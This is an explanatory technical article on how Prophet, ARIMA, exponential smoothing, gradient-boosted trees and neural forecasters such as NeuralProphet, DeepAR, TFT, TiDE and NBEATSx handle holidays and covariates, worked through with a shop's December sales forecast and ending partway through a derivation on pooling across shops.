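# Comparing deep-learning forecasters with Prophet and other established tools on covariates and holiday effects

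## Prophet, neural forecasters and the question of a fair comparison

Time series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from a record of its past, such as daily sales, hourly electricity load or weekly hospital admissions. In 2017 Facebook (now Meta) released Prophet, a free forecasting program. Prophet forecasts one series at a time by adding up a trend, repeating seasonal cycles and the effects of holidays. Neural forecasters use neural networks, which are models with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training to reduce the error on past data. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of weights. Developers of neural forecasters often compare them with Prophet and with older statistical tools, such as exponential smoothing (which gives recent observations the most weight) and ARIMA (which forecasts from a series' own recent values and recent errors).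 Which model does best depends a good deal on what information about holidays, prices and weather the tester gave each one, how much history each received, and how the tester scored the errors.

### One shop, 28 days ahead

Suppose a shop manager has three years of daily sales figures, which form the series. After closing time on Monday 30 November 2026, she wants a forecast for every day from 1 to 28 December so that she can order stock and plan shifts. The forecast origin is when she issues the forecast, here closing time on 30 November, and she may use only information available by then. The horizon is the number of future time steps she forecasts from that origin, here 28 days.

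A series like hers usually has a trend and some seasonality. In *Time series components*, a chapter of their textbook on demand forecasting, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen (2023) define a trend as a predictable rise or fall in the level of a series, and seasonality as a consistent pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle. The shop has a weekly cycle, with more sales on Saturdays than on Tuesdays, and a yearly one, with more in December than in February. The seasonality may be additive, so that a Saturday brings, say, 200 extra sales whatever the general level, or multiplicative, so that the increase grows with the business and a Saturday brings, say, 30 percent more than an average day. The two assumptions give quite different forecasts once the shop has doubled in size.

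A holiday effect is the departure from the usual pattern on and around a holiday. The shop is closed on Christmas Day and sells nothing, but in the week before it sells far more than usual. Christmas has a fixed date, but Easter moves. Easter Sunday fell on 20 April in 2025 and on 5 April in 2026, and in 2027 it falls on 28 March, so a yearly cycle tied to the date puts the Easter rush in the wrong week. In *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, Kolassa and colleagues count Easter and the Chinese New Year as a "non-periodic" kind of seasonality, while Prophet's developers keep holidays apart from the seasonal cycles. Examples of holiday effects are scarce, with only three Christmases in the manager's three years of data, compared with about 156 Saturdays.

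The simplest forecast worth having for such a series is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point of the last cycle. With a weekly cycle, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's sales. If $y_t$ is the sales figure for day $t$, and $T$ is the last day on record, the forecast for $h$ days ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-7k},$$

where $k$ is $h/7$ rounded up to a whole number, so that the formula always lands in the last recorded week. For 25 December, $h$ is 25 and $k$ is 4, and the formula returns the sales of Friday 27 November. That was Black Friday. The forecast for a day on which the shop is shut is therefore the takings of one of the busiest days of the year, and the same figure serves for the other three Fridays in the horizon.

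A version that repeats the value from the same date of the previous year would handle Christmas better and the days of the week worse. Kolassa and colleagues, in *Low-hanging fruit*, their chapter on simple forecasts, suggest using whichever cycle has the larger swings, or averaging the two. To show why this step is worth including, they cite work by Morlidge across several businesses, in which half of the forecasts were no better than repeating the last observation.

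A covariate is any input to the model other than the past of the series itself. The most important property of a covariate is when its values become available. The calendar is a known-future covariate, because on 30 November the manager already knows which of the next 28 days are Saturdays or holidays. Her prices and promotions are also known-future covariates, for as far ahead as she has fixed them. The number of people who walk through the door is a past-only covariate, because she has counts only up to 30 November. The shop's location is a static covariate, a fixed property of the series, and is useful only when one model serves many shops, because it never varies within a single shop.

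Weather is a more awkward covariate because a forecast made on 30 November can only use a prediction of the temperature on 24 December. In *Causal models and predictors*, Kolassa and colleagues warn against testing a sales forecast with the weather that actually occurred, because such a test leaves out the error in the weather prediction. They recommend looking first for covariates whose values are known in advance. They also say that correlation alone doesn't make a covariate useful. For example, ice cream sales and temperature rise together every summer, but a model with a yearly cycle may already capture most of what temperature could add.

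### Models for one series and models for many

Prophet is a local model: an analyst fits it separately to each series. A chain of 200 shops needs 200 fitted Prophet models, and whatever the data from one shop reveal about Christmas does nothing for the model of another. A global model is one model trained on many series together. N-BEATS, a neural network made of stacked blocks in which each block works on what the earlier ones left unexplained, can serve as an example. If the chain trains it on all 200 shops, a single set of weights produces every shop's forecast, and the training data hold 600 shop-Christmases where each Prophet model has three. (They are far from 600 independent cases, since all the shops share the same three Decembers.)

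Developers train a pretrained model on a large collection of series, and users then apply it to new ones. *Foundation models developed for forecasting*, part of a book on such models from the publisher Manning, covers three examples: Chronos, TimeGPT and Lag-Llama. A forecast for a shop is zero-shot if the training data did not include the shop's own series. The term can mislead, because the model still takes the shop's recent sales as input. It just doesn't adjust its weights to that shop.

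These labels describe how a model was trained, so the same network can fall under different ones. Manning outlines an exercise from another chapter of the book that illustrates this with N-BEATS. The network is first trained on the monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The exercise then compares three ways of forecasting a new monthly series: using the trained network as it is (zero-shot), training it further on the new series (fine-tuning), and training a network from scratch on that series. The last of these is a local model, like Prophet, though all three use the N-BEATS architecture. Readers who are told that a neural network beat Prophet therefore also need to know what data the network was trained on.

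Neural networks and large pretrained models are now ordinary teaching material in forecasting. The Python edition of *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, a standard textbook, has new chapters on both, as the International Institute of Forecasters announced in *Forecasting* (2025).

### Where Prophet came from and where it stands

Sean Taylor and Ben Letham of Facebook released Prophet for Python and R on 23 February 2017. *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017), which followed in August, addresses companies' need for far more good forecasts than their few skilled forecasters can produce. Taylor and Letham use "scale" to mean many people making forecasts, many kinds of problem, and more forecasts than anyone can check by hand. They regard computing power as the easy part. Their intended user is an analyst who knows the product well but has little training in time series. Such a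 person will not know how to set the orders of an ARIMA model, but can supply a list of holidays, the date of a product launch or an estimate of the size of the market, and Prophet accepts all of these.

Taylor and Letham's launch post, *Prophet* (2017), describes a tool for hourly, daily or weekly observations that cover at least a few months, preferably a year, with strong weekly and yearly cycles, irregular holidays known in advance, some gaps and outliers, and occasional changes of trend. The shop fits that description well, but its horizon is short by comparison with Facebook's, which were typically 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. This may matter because Prophet fits a curve through time and does not explicitly model how one day's value depends on the days just before it. Meta's announcement of *NeuralProphet*, a neural successor to Prophet, presents adding that dependence as an advantage when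 the near future depends on the current state of the system.

Prophet became a common baseline, the reference against which researchers judge a new model, because it was convenient. In early 2017 Taylor and Letham knew of few open-source forecasting packages in Python, a language that neural network researchers use heavily. Prophet runs on default settings, usually fits in under a second, tolerates missing days and takes a list of holidays. Later software made it even easier to include in comparisons. CRAN's *Introduction to the fable interface for prophet* documents a way for R users to run it in the same workflow as other models. Familiarity also helped, and Meta ranks Prophet among the most popular forecasting tools inside and outside the company. This convenience doesn't show that Prophet is hard to beat. A network that beats it may still lose to the seasonal naive forecast, and a study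 that leaves out that forecast would miss this.

Prophet is still available. Facebook's *Prophet* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists version 1.5.0, with files that PyPI verified on 5 October 2026. The R package record, Duong, Taylor and Letham's *Automatic Forecasting Procedure* (2026), lists Cuong Duong as maintainer and shows 20,474 GitHub stars, or user bookmarks. Commercial software also includes versions of it. Infor's *Auto PROPHET* documentation describes the company's own implementation for demand planning, which allows only a limited number of trend changes. "Prophet" in a comparison therefore may not refer to Facebook's code.

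Development, however, seems to have all but stopped. According to a notice in a mirror of the Facebook project's README on the code-hosting site GitLink, Prophet has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released on 1 August 2026. The maintainers will accept bug fixes, dependency updates and changes that bring the R package level with the Python one, but they plan no new features. A mirror is weaker evidence than the project's own repository, but the changes listed for version 1.5.0 are consistent with the notice. They repair the cross-validation and scoring functions, reorganise some code and add support for a newer version of Python.

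A frozen Prophet helps readers of comparisons because future tests will use much the same model, while the neural ones keep changing. Older tests are less uniform, since Prophet supported extra covariates only from version 0.2, released in September 2017. The holiday data have also changed. The Python version takes its country holidays from a separate package that has its own updates, and according to the README, the R version on CRAN, the main R archive, is out of date and newer releases have updated holidays. Two tests of "Prophet with holidays" may therefore have used different calendars.

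### What a score mixes together

Suppose a consultant tells the shop manager that a neural network's forecasts for her shop had 15 percent less error than Prophet's. The network may be a better model, but the gap could also come partly or entirely from differences in information, training history or tuning. The network may have received her promotion plan while Prophet received only the dates. It may have trained on 200 shops and Prophet on one. Or the consultant may have tried fifty configurations of the network and run Prophet once, on its defaults. The score alone cannot separate these explanations.

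Prophet's own paper compares it mostly with methods that captured less of the seasonality. Taylor and Letham took the number of events that people created on Facebook each day and compared Prophet with four automated methods from a well-known R package. They forecast from nine dates, one per quarter after the first year, and Prophet had the lowest percentage error at every horizon they plotted. But the automatic ARIMA captured no seasonality, and the exponential smoothing and seasonal naive forecasts had a weekly cycle but no yearly one. Only TBATS, a smoothing method built for several cycles at once, had both, and it too overreacted to the dip at the end of the year. In a footnote, Taylor and Letham concede that ARIMA can take seasonal covariates, but explain that adding them makes fitting extremely slow and requires expertise that novices lack. That is a reasonable argument about convenience,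 but it leaves open how accurate ARIMA would have been with a yearly cycle.

In the same experiment, Prophet's forecasts also depended on the history available. At the first of three dates for which Taylor and Letham plot forecasts, Prophet had a single year of data and slightly overfitted the yearly cycle, treating some accidents of that year as a pattern. At the third date, the forecast missed a recent change in trend, whereas a forecast that included the latest three months of data showed the change. The same model can therefore look good or bad on the same series depending on the date from which the tester starts the forecast. Taylor and Letham also point out that a long history can make forecasts worse when the model is wrong for the series, as when someone forecasts a growing series by its overall average.

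If tuning put any method at a disadvantage, it was Prophet, which ran on default settings. Taylor and Letham thought that adjustments might have improved it further. It is hard to say how a benchmark should treat Prophet, because they designed it for an analyst who inspects the forecasts and corrects the model. Running it untouched on thousands of series leaves out the analyst. However, they acknowledged in the paper that they had only anecdotal evidence that an analyst's corrections improve accuracy, and they claimed in the launch post that the defaults often match the accuracy of skilled forecasters. A default run is a legitimate test of that claim, provided that the tester does not present it as the best Prophet can do.

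It is also not obvious what equal treatment would be. Suppose the network can use a shop's past visitor counts, but Prophet cannot use them without a forecast of future visitors. A researcher who wants to know whether the network's design is any good needs a test that withholds the counts from both, because it shows which model does more with the same information. The shop's manager presumably cares about which tool would serve the shop better, and testing that means giving the network everything it can use. The two tests might well produce different winners.

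## How Prophet and other established tools model holidays and covariates

To give Prophet everything it can use, a tester has to know what its equation has room for. Taylor and Letham write a series as a sum of four terms,

$$y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $g(t)$ is the trend, $s(t)$ the seasonal cycles, $h(t)$ the holiday effects and $\varepsilon_t$ normally distributed noise. In this basic form the only input is the date. Fitting the model means choosing the numbers inside the first three terms so that their sum follows the past closely. Forecasting means evaluating the same three terms at future dates.

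### Trend and seasonal cycles

The default trend is a line that can change slope at certain dates, the changepoints. If these are $c_1, c_2, \dots$, then

$$g(t) = \Big(k + \sum_{j:\,c_j \le t}\delta_j\Big)\,t + \Big(m - \sum_{j:\,c_j \le t} c_j\,\delta_j\Big),$$

where $k$ is the initial slope, $m$ the starting level and $\delta_j$ the change of slope at $c_j$. The second sum only keeps the line from jumping when its slope changes.

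An analyst can specify the changepoints, which are dates when the trend's slope may change, such as the date of a product launch. Otherwise, according to Facebook's *trend changepoints*, Prophet spaces 25 candidate dates evenly over the first 80 percent of the history and puts a prior on the changes in slope, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, so most candidates end up with almost no change. Its scale, 0.05 by default, controls how flexible the trend is.

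The shop manager's history runs from December 2023 to November 2026, so her last candidate date for a changepoint falls in late April 2026. If a competitor closed in August and her sales have climbed faster since, the trend line cannot steepen to match. Facebook set this rule to leave enough data after the last changepoint to project the trend, and to avoid overfitting fluctuations at the end. An analyst who disagrees can raise the share of the history open to changepoints to 90 percent. Facebook's *Saving models* also lists two other built-in trends: a flat line, and logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling the analyst supplies.

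Each seasonal cycle is a sum of sine and cosine waves, known as a Fourier series:

$$s(t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(a_n\cos\frac{2\pi n t}{P} + b_n\sin\frac{2\pi n t}{P}\right).$$

$P$ is the length of the cycle in days, and $N$ sets how quickly the pattern can change within it. The defaults are $N=3$ for the weekly cycle and $N=10$ for the yearly cycle. With daily data, $N=3$ is enough to reproduce any pattern across the seven days of the week. The yearly cycle is much coarser because its fastest wave repeats every 36.5 days, so it can fit a broad rise through December but not a closure on the 25th. A larger $N$ allows sharper changes but risks overfitting.

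Which cycles Prophet fits by default also depends on the length of the history. According to the R manual by Duong and colleagues, the automatic setting turns on the yearly cycle only when the history covers at least two years. A test that uses 18 months of data and the default settings therefore evaluates Prophet without a yearly cycle.

### One coefficient for each holiday

The holiday term is a regression on indicator variables, which equal 1 on certain days and 0 on all others. If $D_i$ is the set of past and future dates of holiday $i$, then

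$$h(t) = Z(t)\,\kappa = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\kappa_i\,\mathbf{1}(t\in D_i), \qquad \kappa_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,\nu^2).$$

$Z(t)$ is the row of $L$ indicators for day $t$, and $\kappa_i$ is the amount by which holiday $i$ raises or lowers the series. Easter Sunday has the same indicator every year, whatever its date, so sales on 20 April 2025 affect the forecast for 28 March 2027.

The analyst supplies the holiday dates in a table with one row per occurrence. As Facebook's *Modeling Holidays* explains, the table must cover both the history and the forecast period. If it lists only past Christmases, Prophet estimates the Christmas effect but leaves it out of the forecast. This is correct for an event that will not recur, such as a week of roadworks outside a shop, but for Christmas it is a serious mistake that is easy to miss.

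The table can also give each holiday a window of surrounding days. A lower window of −1 adds Christmas Eve to Christmas, and an upper window of 1 on Thanksgiving adds Black Friday. Each day in the window gets its own coefficient, as if it were another holiday. LinkedIn's forecasting model Silverkite does the same, according to LinkedIn's *Holidays and Events*. Windows can describe a rush that builds for a week and then stops abruptly, but each added day requires another coefficient. A window from seven days before Christmas to Christmas Day needs eight coefficients, and the manager has three observations for each. The model doesn't constrain the effects for neighboring days, such as 22 and 23 December, to be similar.

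An analyst can have Prophet add a country's public holidays instead of typing in the dates. Prophet takes the dates from Vacanza's *Holidays*, a Python package that generates government-designated holidays, which are not always the days that matter to a shop. For example, the United States list in an older copy of Prophet's documentation, notebook.community's *seasonality, holiday effects, and regressors*, includes Columbus Day and Veterans Day but neither Easter nor Black Friday. The list also has a separate entry for "Christmas Day (Observed)", the substitute day off when Christmas falls on a weekend, which has even fewer past examples than Christmas itself.

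A Prophet model accepts the built-in holiday calendar of only one country. The function that adds the calendar doesn't accept a state or province, but Packt's *Adding default state/province holidays* shows how to build a regional table with a second function. Its tables contain only names and dates, so the analyst still has to add the windows of days around each holiday. A study that reports using "Prophet with holidays" may have used only the national calendar without windows, which would leave out most of the shop's Christmas rush.

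### How far the prior shrinks an effect

The prior pulls each holiday's coefficient towards zero, and the value of $\nu$ determines how hard. Holding the trend and the seasonal cycles fixed makes the arithmetic simple, although Prophet in fact fits all the terms together. Suppose a holiday has occurred $n$ times. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be the residuals on those days, meaning the actual values minus the trend and cycles, and let $\bar r$ be their mean. Each residual is the true effect plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. By default Prophet looks for the most probable coefficient given both the data and the prior (the maximum a posteriori estimate), which here means minimising

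$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(r_i-\kappa)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\kappa^2}{2\nu^2}.$$

The first part penalises a poor fit to the past holidays and the second penalises a large effect. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\kappa = \bar r\cdot\frac{n\nu^2}{n\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the observed effect is −0.30 on a series rescaled so that its largest value is about 1, and $\nu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.05, then after one occurrence the fraction is 1/2 and the estimate is −0.15. If the mean observed effect stays the same after a second occurrence, the fraction rises to 2/3 and the estimate is −0.20. With $\nu = 10$, the estimate is already −0.30 to four decimal places after one occurrence, including any noise in the observed effect.

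Prophet's prior on holiday effects has a default standard deviation of 10, and Duong and colleagues list the same value for seasonality. Because Prophet rescales the series before fitting, this prior allows effects far larger than anything in the data, and notebook.community describes it as "very little regularization". In practice, default Prophet estimates a holiday's effect as the average of the past residuals for that holiday.

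Whether this is a fault depends on the holiday. Suppose the true effect is −0.25 and chance took off another 0.05. The default estimate of −0.30 is much closer to the truth than the −0.15 from the tight prior. But suppose Columbus Day has no effect on the shop's sales, and last year's were 0.05 low by chance. The default carries the whole error into the next forecast, while the tight prior halves it. The default therefore adds a small error on each minor holiday, but it suits Christmas, whose large effect a tight prior would shrink too much. An analyst can avoid this trade-off by setting a separate prior scale for each holiday, but a test on default settings doesn't use that option.

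Facebook's documentation demonstrates shrinkage on the logarithm of daily views of the Wikipedia page about Peyton Manning, an American football quarterback. Its holiday table lists 14 of his playoff dates and enters the three Super Bowls among them again as a separate holiday, so their effect is added to the playoff effect. With the default prior scale, the playoff effect on the day is 1.22 and the Super Bowl adds 1.20. Because the model fits the logarithm of views, the two effects together multiply the views expected from the trend and cycles alone by about eleven. With a prior scale of 1, the Super Bowl effect falls to 0.69 and the playoff effect rises to 1.36. The two holidays overlap, so when the prior shrinks the one with few examples, part of its effect moves to the other.

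The copy at notebook.community, from a later version, repeats the exercise with a scale of 0.05. The Super Bowl effect falls only from 1.23 to 0.96, and the playoff effect hardly changes. This prior is twenty times tighter than the older version's scale of 1, yet it shrinks the effect less. By the formula above, a scale of 1 should cause almost no shrinkage on a rescaled series, so the older figures probably come from software that applied the prior differently. Prior scales reported in old tests may therefore have a different effect in the current version.

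Prophet's default uncertainty intervals leave out uncertainty about the seasonal and holiday coefficients, so they do not reflect how few examples a holiday has. The interval for Christmas Eve is about as wide as for an ordinary day that week, even though its coefficient is estimated from only three observations. Analysts can include this uncertainty by requesting full Bayesian sampling, which is slower.

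### Prices, weather and multiplicative effects

Other covariates, which Prophet's documentation calls extra regressors, enter the same way as holidays. Each adds one column and one coefficient, so a price $x_t$ contributes $\beta x_t$. Prophet standardises the column first, unless it contains only zeros and ones, and gives $\beta$ the same default prior as a holiday. The column needs a value for every day of the horizon, so the analyst must first forecast any past-only covariate, such as visitor counts. The effect is linear, so one extra degree of temperature adds the same number of sales at 5 °C as at 30 °C, unless the analyst adds another column, such as the number of degrees above 20.

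Seasonal, holiday and regressor effects can be additive or multiplicative. If $A(t)$ is the sum of the additive effects and $M(t)$ the sum of the multiplicative ones, the forecast is

$$\hat y(t) = g(t)\,\big(1+M(t)\big) + A(t).$$

By default, Prophet puts seasonal cycles, holidays and regressors in the additive term $A(t)$. Facebook's *multiplicative seasonality* shows the result on a growing series of airline passenger numbers, where the fitted yearly swing is too large at the start and too small at the end. Changing a single setting makes all three multiplicative, except for any regressor the analyst sets separately. If the shop has doubled in size over three years, an additive coefficient for 23 December averages a small early rush with a large recent one and comes out too low for 2026. For such a shop, this setting could easily matter more than the prior.

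### What Prophet's design leaves out

Prophet applies the same Christmas coefficient whatever day of the week Christmas falls on. Suppose a shop closes every Christmas, and the trend and yearly cycle put its late-December sales at 600 a day. The weekly cycle subtracts 100 on Mondays and 50 on Wednesdays, changes nothing on Thursdays and adds 150 on Fridays. The last three Christmases fell on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Thursday, so the shop's sales of zero were 500, 550 and 600 below expectation, and the coefficient under the default prior is about −550. For Christmas 2026, a Friday, Prophet therefore forecasts 600 + 150 − 550, or about 200 sales, even though the shop will be shut.

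The multiplicative setting doesn't solve this, because it adds the percentages before applying them to the trend. If Saturdays add 30 percent and a holiday subtracts 20 percent, a holiday on a Saturday comes out 10 percent above the trend, whereas applying one effect after the other would put it 4 percent above. Taylor and Letham suggest taking the logarithm of the series, which makes the effects multiply, but this fails on closed days because zero has no logarithm. The manager would probably do best to delete the closed days from the history, since Prophet tolerates gaps, and set the forecast for future closed days to zero herself.

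An analyst can manually add an interaction between the weekday and a holiday or season. The notebook.community copy shows two ways to do this for the Manning series: a regressor that equals 1 only on Sundays during the football season, and separate weekly cycles for the season and the rest of the year. The manager could also give holidays that fall on a weekend a separate column. But someone has to think of each interaction, and each new column splits an already small set of examples.

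Taylor and Letham also assume that holidays act independently of each other, so when two coincide, the model adds their effects. If a local festival and Easter Monday each cut sales by 60 percent and fall on the same day, the multiplicative forecast for that day is below zero. The model also doesn't use one holiday to estimate another, so a newly created public holiday starts with an effect of zero even if the history contains a dozen similar holidays.

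Prophet also has no term for the latest observations. If sales ran 50 above the fitted curve every day last week, tomorrow's forecast still lies on the curve. Refitting with last week's data moves the curve a little, but by default the trend cannot change slope in the final fifth of the history. Each shop's model is also fitted without data from the rest of the chain. Prophet centres the prior for each shop's Christmas effect on zero, although the chain's average effect would be a natural centre.

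### ARIMA with regressors

An ARIMA model can use the same holiday columns as Prophet. In regression with ARIMA errors, the covariates explain what they can, and an ARIMA model describes the remainder. In the simplest case,

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta^\top x_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t = \varphi\,\eta_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ holds the covariates for day $t$, including the holiday indicators, and $\eta_t$ is the part they leave unexplained. Prophet treats that part as pure noise, apart from its more flexible trend. Here some of it carries over. If $\varphi$ is 0.6 and today's sales are 50 above what the covariates imply, tomorrow's forecast goes up by 30 and the next day's by 18. After a week the adjustment is under 2. The extra term can therefore help a good deal with tomorrow's forecast and hardly at all with one for four weeks ahead, which is one reason why the horizon affects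 how Prophet compares with ARIMA.

The usual software fits these coefficients without a prior, which is nearly equivalent to using Prophet's very loose default prior. Given identical columns, the two models should estimate similar holiday effects. An analyst can also add the same sine and cosine columns that Prophet uses for the yearly cycle, and model the weekly cycle with a seasonal ARIMA term.

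Leaving out the holiday columns also makes forecasts for ordinary days less accurate. A seasonal ARIMA model without a Christmas indicator treats the zero on 25 December as an ordinary low value and carries part of the drop into its forecasts for the next day and the same weekday a week later.

Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026), in *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, stress that analysts choose different ARIMA orders and amounts of differencing (replacing values by their changes). They therefore compare Prophet with automatically selected, hand-specified and seasonal ARIMA models. A reader of any comparison with "ARIMA" needs to know which version the tester ran and which covariates it received.

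### Exponential smoothing

The standard form of exponential smoothing takes no covariates at all. It keeps running estimates of the level and the seasonal pattern, often with a trend as well, and revises them after every observation. Without a trend, and with an additive weekly pattern, the level after day $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,(y_t - s_{t-7}) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

where $s_{t-7}$ is the latest seasonal estimate for that weekday and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the new observation. Take $\alpha = 0.3$ and the shop's level of 600. On Thursday 25 December 2025 the shop sells nothing, and the level drops to 420. The forecast for the Friday is then 570 instead of 750, although nothing about the shop has changed. The method also lowers its estimate for Thursdays, which affects the following week.

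Forecasters have long had ways to handle holidays with smoothing methods. They can replace each holiday in the history with a typical value, smooth the cleaned series, and then adjust the forecast for upcoming holidays. They can also estimate the holiday effects by regression and smooth what is left, and some packages include regressors in the smoothing model. A test that runs the standard smoothing method on raw data but gives Prophet a holiday calendar therefore compares different inputs as well as different models. The gap in accuracy could be large for a forecast issued in early January, because the smoothing method has just been updated on data distorted by Christmas and New Year.

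### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the day is a Saturday or the price is below £10, and predicts a constant for each final group, or leaf. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence. Each new tree fits the remaining errors, and the model adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the running total.

Tree-based models have no built-in way to represent time, so the analyst has to turn forecasting into a table. Each row is one day in one shop, and the target is that day's sales. The columns might hold the weekday, the month, the price, a holiday flag, the number of days until Christmas, and lags, which are past values such as sales 28 days earlier. Past visitor counts are easy to add as another lag. The trees can also find interactions that the analyst hasn't specified. For example, a split on the holiday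 flag followed by one on the weekday gives a Friday holiday its own prediction. Splits on temperature can approximate a curve.

But the trees need enough examples to make these splits. LightGBM, a widely used boosting package, requires at least 20 rows in every leaf by default. In a model of one shop, the three Christmas Days must therefore share a leaf with at least 17 other days, and averaging may largely hide the closure. Training on all 200 shops provides 600 Christmas rows, enough for a separate leaf, so boosted trees tend to make more sense as a global model. Fitting them to one series at a time, to match Prophet, may put them at a disadvantage, particularly on holidays.

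The choice of lags also depends on the horizon. On 30 November the manager has last week's sales, but for a forecast of 20 December, sales from seven days earlier are not yet known. She can limit the model to lags of 28 days or more, train a separate model for each distance ahead, or feed the model's own forecasts back in as if they were sales, in which case early errors spread to later days. The trees also cannot continue an upward trend much beyond the highest sales on record, because with the usual squared-error training each leaf predicts an average of past values. Practitioners often train the trees to predict the ratio of sales to a recent average instead.

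## How neural forecasters use covariates and holidays

A neural network can use the same columns as boosted trees, such as holiday flags, prices and past visitor counts. Networks differ in where a column enters the model and in which data determine its effect. These differences affect whether a network can forecast the shop's closure on 25 December and whether Black Friday distorts its forecast for an ordinary Tuesday.

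### Prophet's components with recent sales added

NeuralProphet stays closest to Prophet. In the paper that Meta staff wrote with university researchers, the forecast is a sum of six terms:

$$\hat y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + E(t) + F(t) + L(t) + A(t).$$

The trend $g$ and the seasonal cycles $s$ have the same form as in Prophet, $E$ covers holidays and other events, and $F$ covers known-future covariates such as prices. The new terms are $A$, an autoregression on the latest values of the series, and $L$, a regression on the latest values of past-only covariates. By default the software includes only the trend and the cycles, so a default run omits holidays and the autoregression that distinguishes NeuralProphet from Prophet.

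For the autoregression, the analyst chooses how many past days $p$ to include and how many days $h$ to forecast at once. The module takes the last $p$ sales figures and returns one contribution for each day ahead:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ji}\,y_{T+1-i}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,h.$$

With 14 past days and a 28-day horizon, the module has 392 weights, and a penalty during training can push the unneeded ones towards zero. The analyst can also add hidden layers to capture curved relationships, but then nobody can read from the weights how much one past day adds to one forecast. Each past-only covariate gets its own module of the same form. The shop manager therefore needs to supply visitor counts only up to 30 November, whereas Prophet would need a forecast of future visitors.

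NeuralProphet models holidays much as Prophet does, with one coefficient for each day in a window around the event. The coefficients don't depend on the weekday, so NeuralProphet, like Prophet, can wrongly forecast sales for a Christmas that falls on a Friday, when the shop is closed.

NeuralProphet's autoregression uses recorded sales as inputs, so a holiday closure can distort later forecasts. A regression with ARIMA errors instead subtracts the estimated Christmas effect before carrying anything over to the next day. Suppose a shop closed on Christmas Day would otherwise have sold 600, and NeuralProphet's weight on the previous day's sales is 0.6. The recorded zero then lowers the forecast for 26 December, issued the evening before, by 360. A coefficient for the day after Christmas could add the 360 back, but NeuralProphet applies the same coefficient however far ahead the forecast is.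 A forecast for 26 December issued on 30 November has no closure among its inputs, so adding 360 to it would be an error. The trained coefficient therefore has to be a compromise between the two cases.

Deleting the closed days suits Prophet, but here the software fills short gaps by linear interpolation. It does this because, with autoregression on, one missing day would remove $p+h$ training examples. The misleading zero for Christmas Day is therefore replaced by roughly the average of the values for 24 and 26 December. Where event flags are missing, the software assumes that no event took place, so an incomplete holiday table produces a wrong forecast without an error message.

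### Networks that take the calendar as an input

Most global networks treat a holiday flag as one input among many instead of giving the holiday its own coefficient, so its effect can vary with the weekday, the price, the shop and recent sales. Like boosted trees, the network can learn these interactions without the modeller specifying them, if it has enough examples.

DeepAR works through a series one day at a time. It keeps a state $u_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the series so far, and updates it with the previous day's sales and the current day's covariates:

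$$u_t = f(u_{t-1},\, y_{t-1},\, x_t), \qquad y_t \sim p\big(\cdot \mid \theta(u_t)\big).$$

In the second expression, the network turns the state into the parameters $\theta$ of a probability distribution for that day's sales. Up to 30 November, it uses actual sales as input. After that, it draws each day's sales from that day's distribution and uses the value as input for the next day, so a bad draw on 5 December affects every later day of that path. Repeating this many times gives a set of possible sales paths for December, and the spread between them measures the uncertainty. The Christmas flag enters at the step for 25 December and can pull that day's distribution towards zero. DeepAR needs each covariate's value at every step, so visitor counts would again need their own forecast.

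The Temporal Fusion Transformer takes past and future inputs separately, so visitor counts can remain past-only. Its distinctive part is variable selection. For each day $t$, the network turns every input $j$ into a list of numbers $\xi_{t,j}$ and mixes these lists:

$$\tilde\xi_t = \sum_j v_{t,j}\,\xi_{t,j}, \qquad v_{t,j}\ge 0, \quad \sum_j v_{t,j}=1.$$

The network computes the weights $v_{t,j}$ from that day's inputs and the static covariates. The holiday flag can have almost no weight in mid-February and a large weight on 24 December, and the weights can differ between a shop on a high street and one in an office district. Later layers combine information across days, including an attention layer that takes a weighted average of information from other days, with weights the network computes from the data. Last December can therefore contribute to this December's forecast if it is in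 the input window. Analysts sometimes read the selection weights as measures of importance, which is risky because a weight gives an input's share of the mixture, while the number of sales a holiday adds also depends on $\xi_{t,j}$ and all the later layers.

TiDE (Time-series Dense Encoder) uses fully connected layers instead of a running state or attention. It compresses each day's covariates into a few numbers and joins them with the recent sales and the static covariates in one long list. The fully connected layers turn this list into a short summary for each day of the horizon. A final small network combines each day's summary with the covariates for the same day. The flag for 25 December can therefore affect that day's forecast directly, without first being compressed together with the rest of the month. This probably helps with closures that last a single day.

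NBEATSx adds covariates to N-BEATS. Each block in the stack reconstructs part of the recent history, subtracts it before passing the remainder to the next block, and contributes to the forecast. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Lift Out, Kick In* that the interpretable version separates the contributions of trend, seasonality and covariates. Its covariate block multiplies the future covariates by coefficients, as Prophet does, but the network computes those coefficients from each series' recent window, so two shops can have different Christmas effects with the same network weights.

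These networks have fixed inputs. If the chain has trained one on prices and holidays, it must retrain the network to add a column for local festivals. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the main limits of the networks that came before pretrained models.

### Why pooling helps with rare holidays

Suppose a chain has 1,000 shops and two years of data. A local model of one shop has two Christmases to learn from, while a global model has 2,000 shop-Christmases. To see how much the larger number is worth, write the percentage effect of Christmas on shop $i$ in year $k$ as

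$$e_{ik} = \kappa + a_k + \varepsilon_{ik},$$

where $\kappa$ is the usual effect, $a_k$ is whatever all the shops had in common that year, such as snow or a weak economy, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is local accident, such as a burst pipe. If these accidents are independent of each other, then averaging over $N$ shops and $K$ years gives an estimate of $\kappa$ with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NK}.$$

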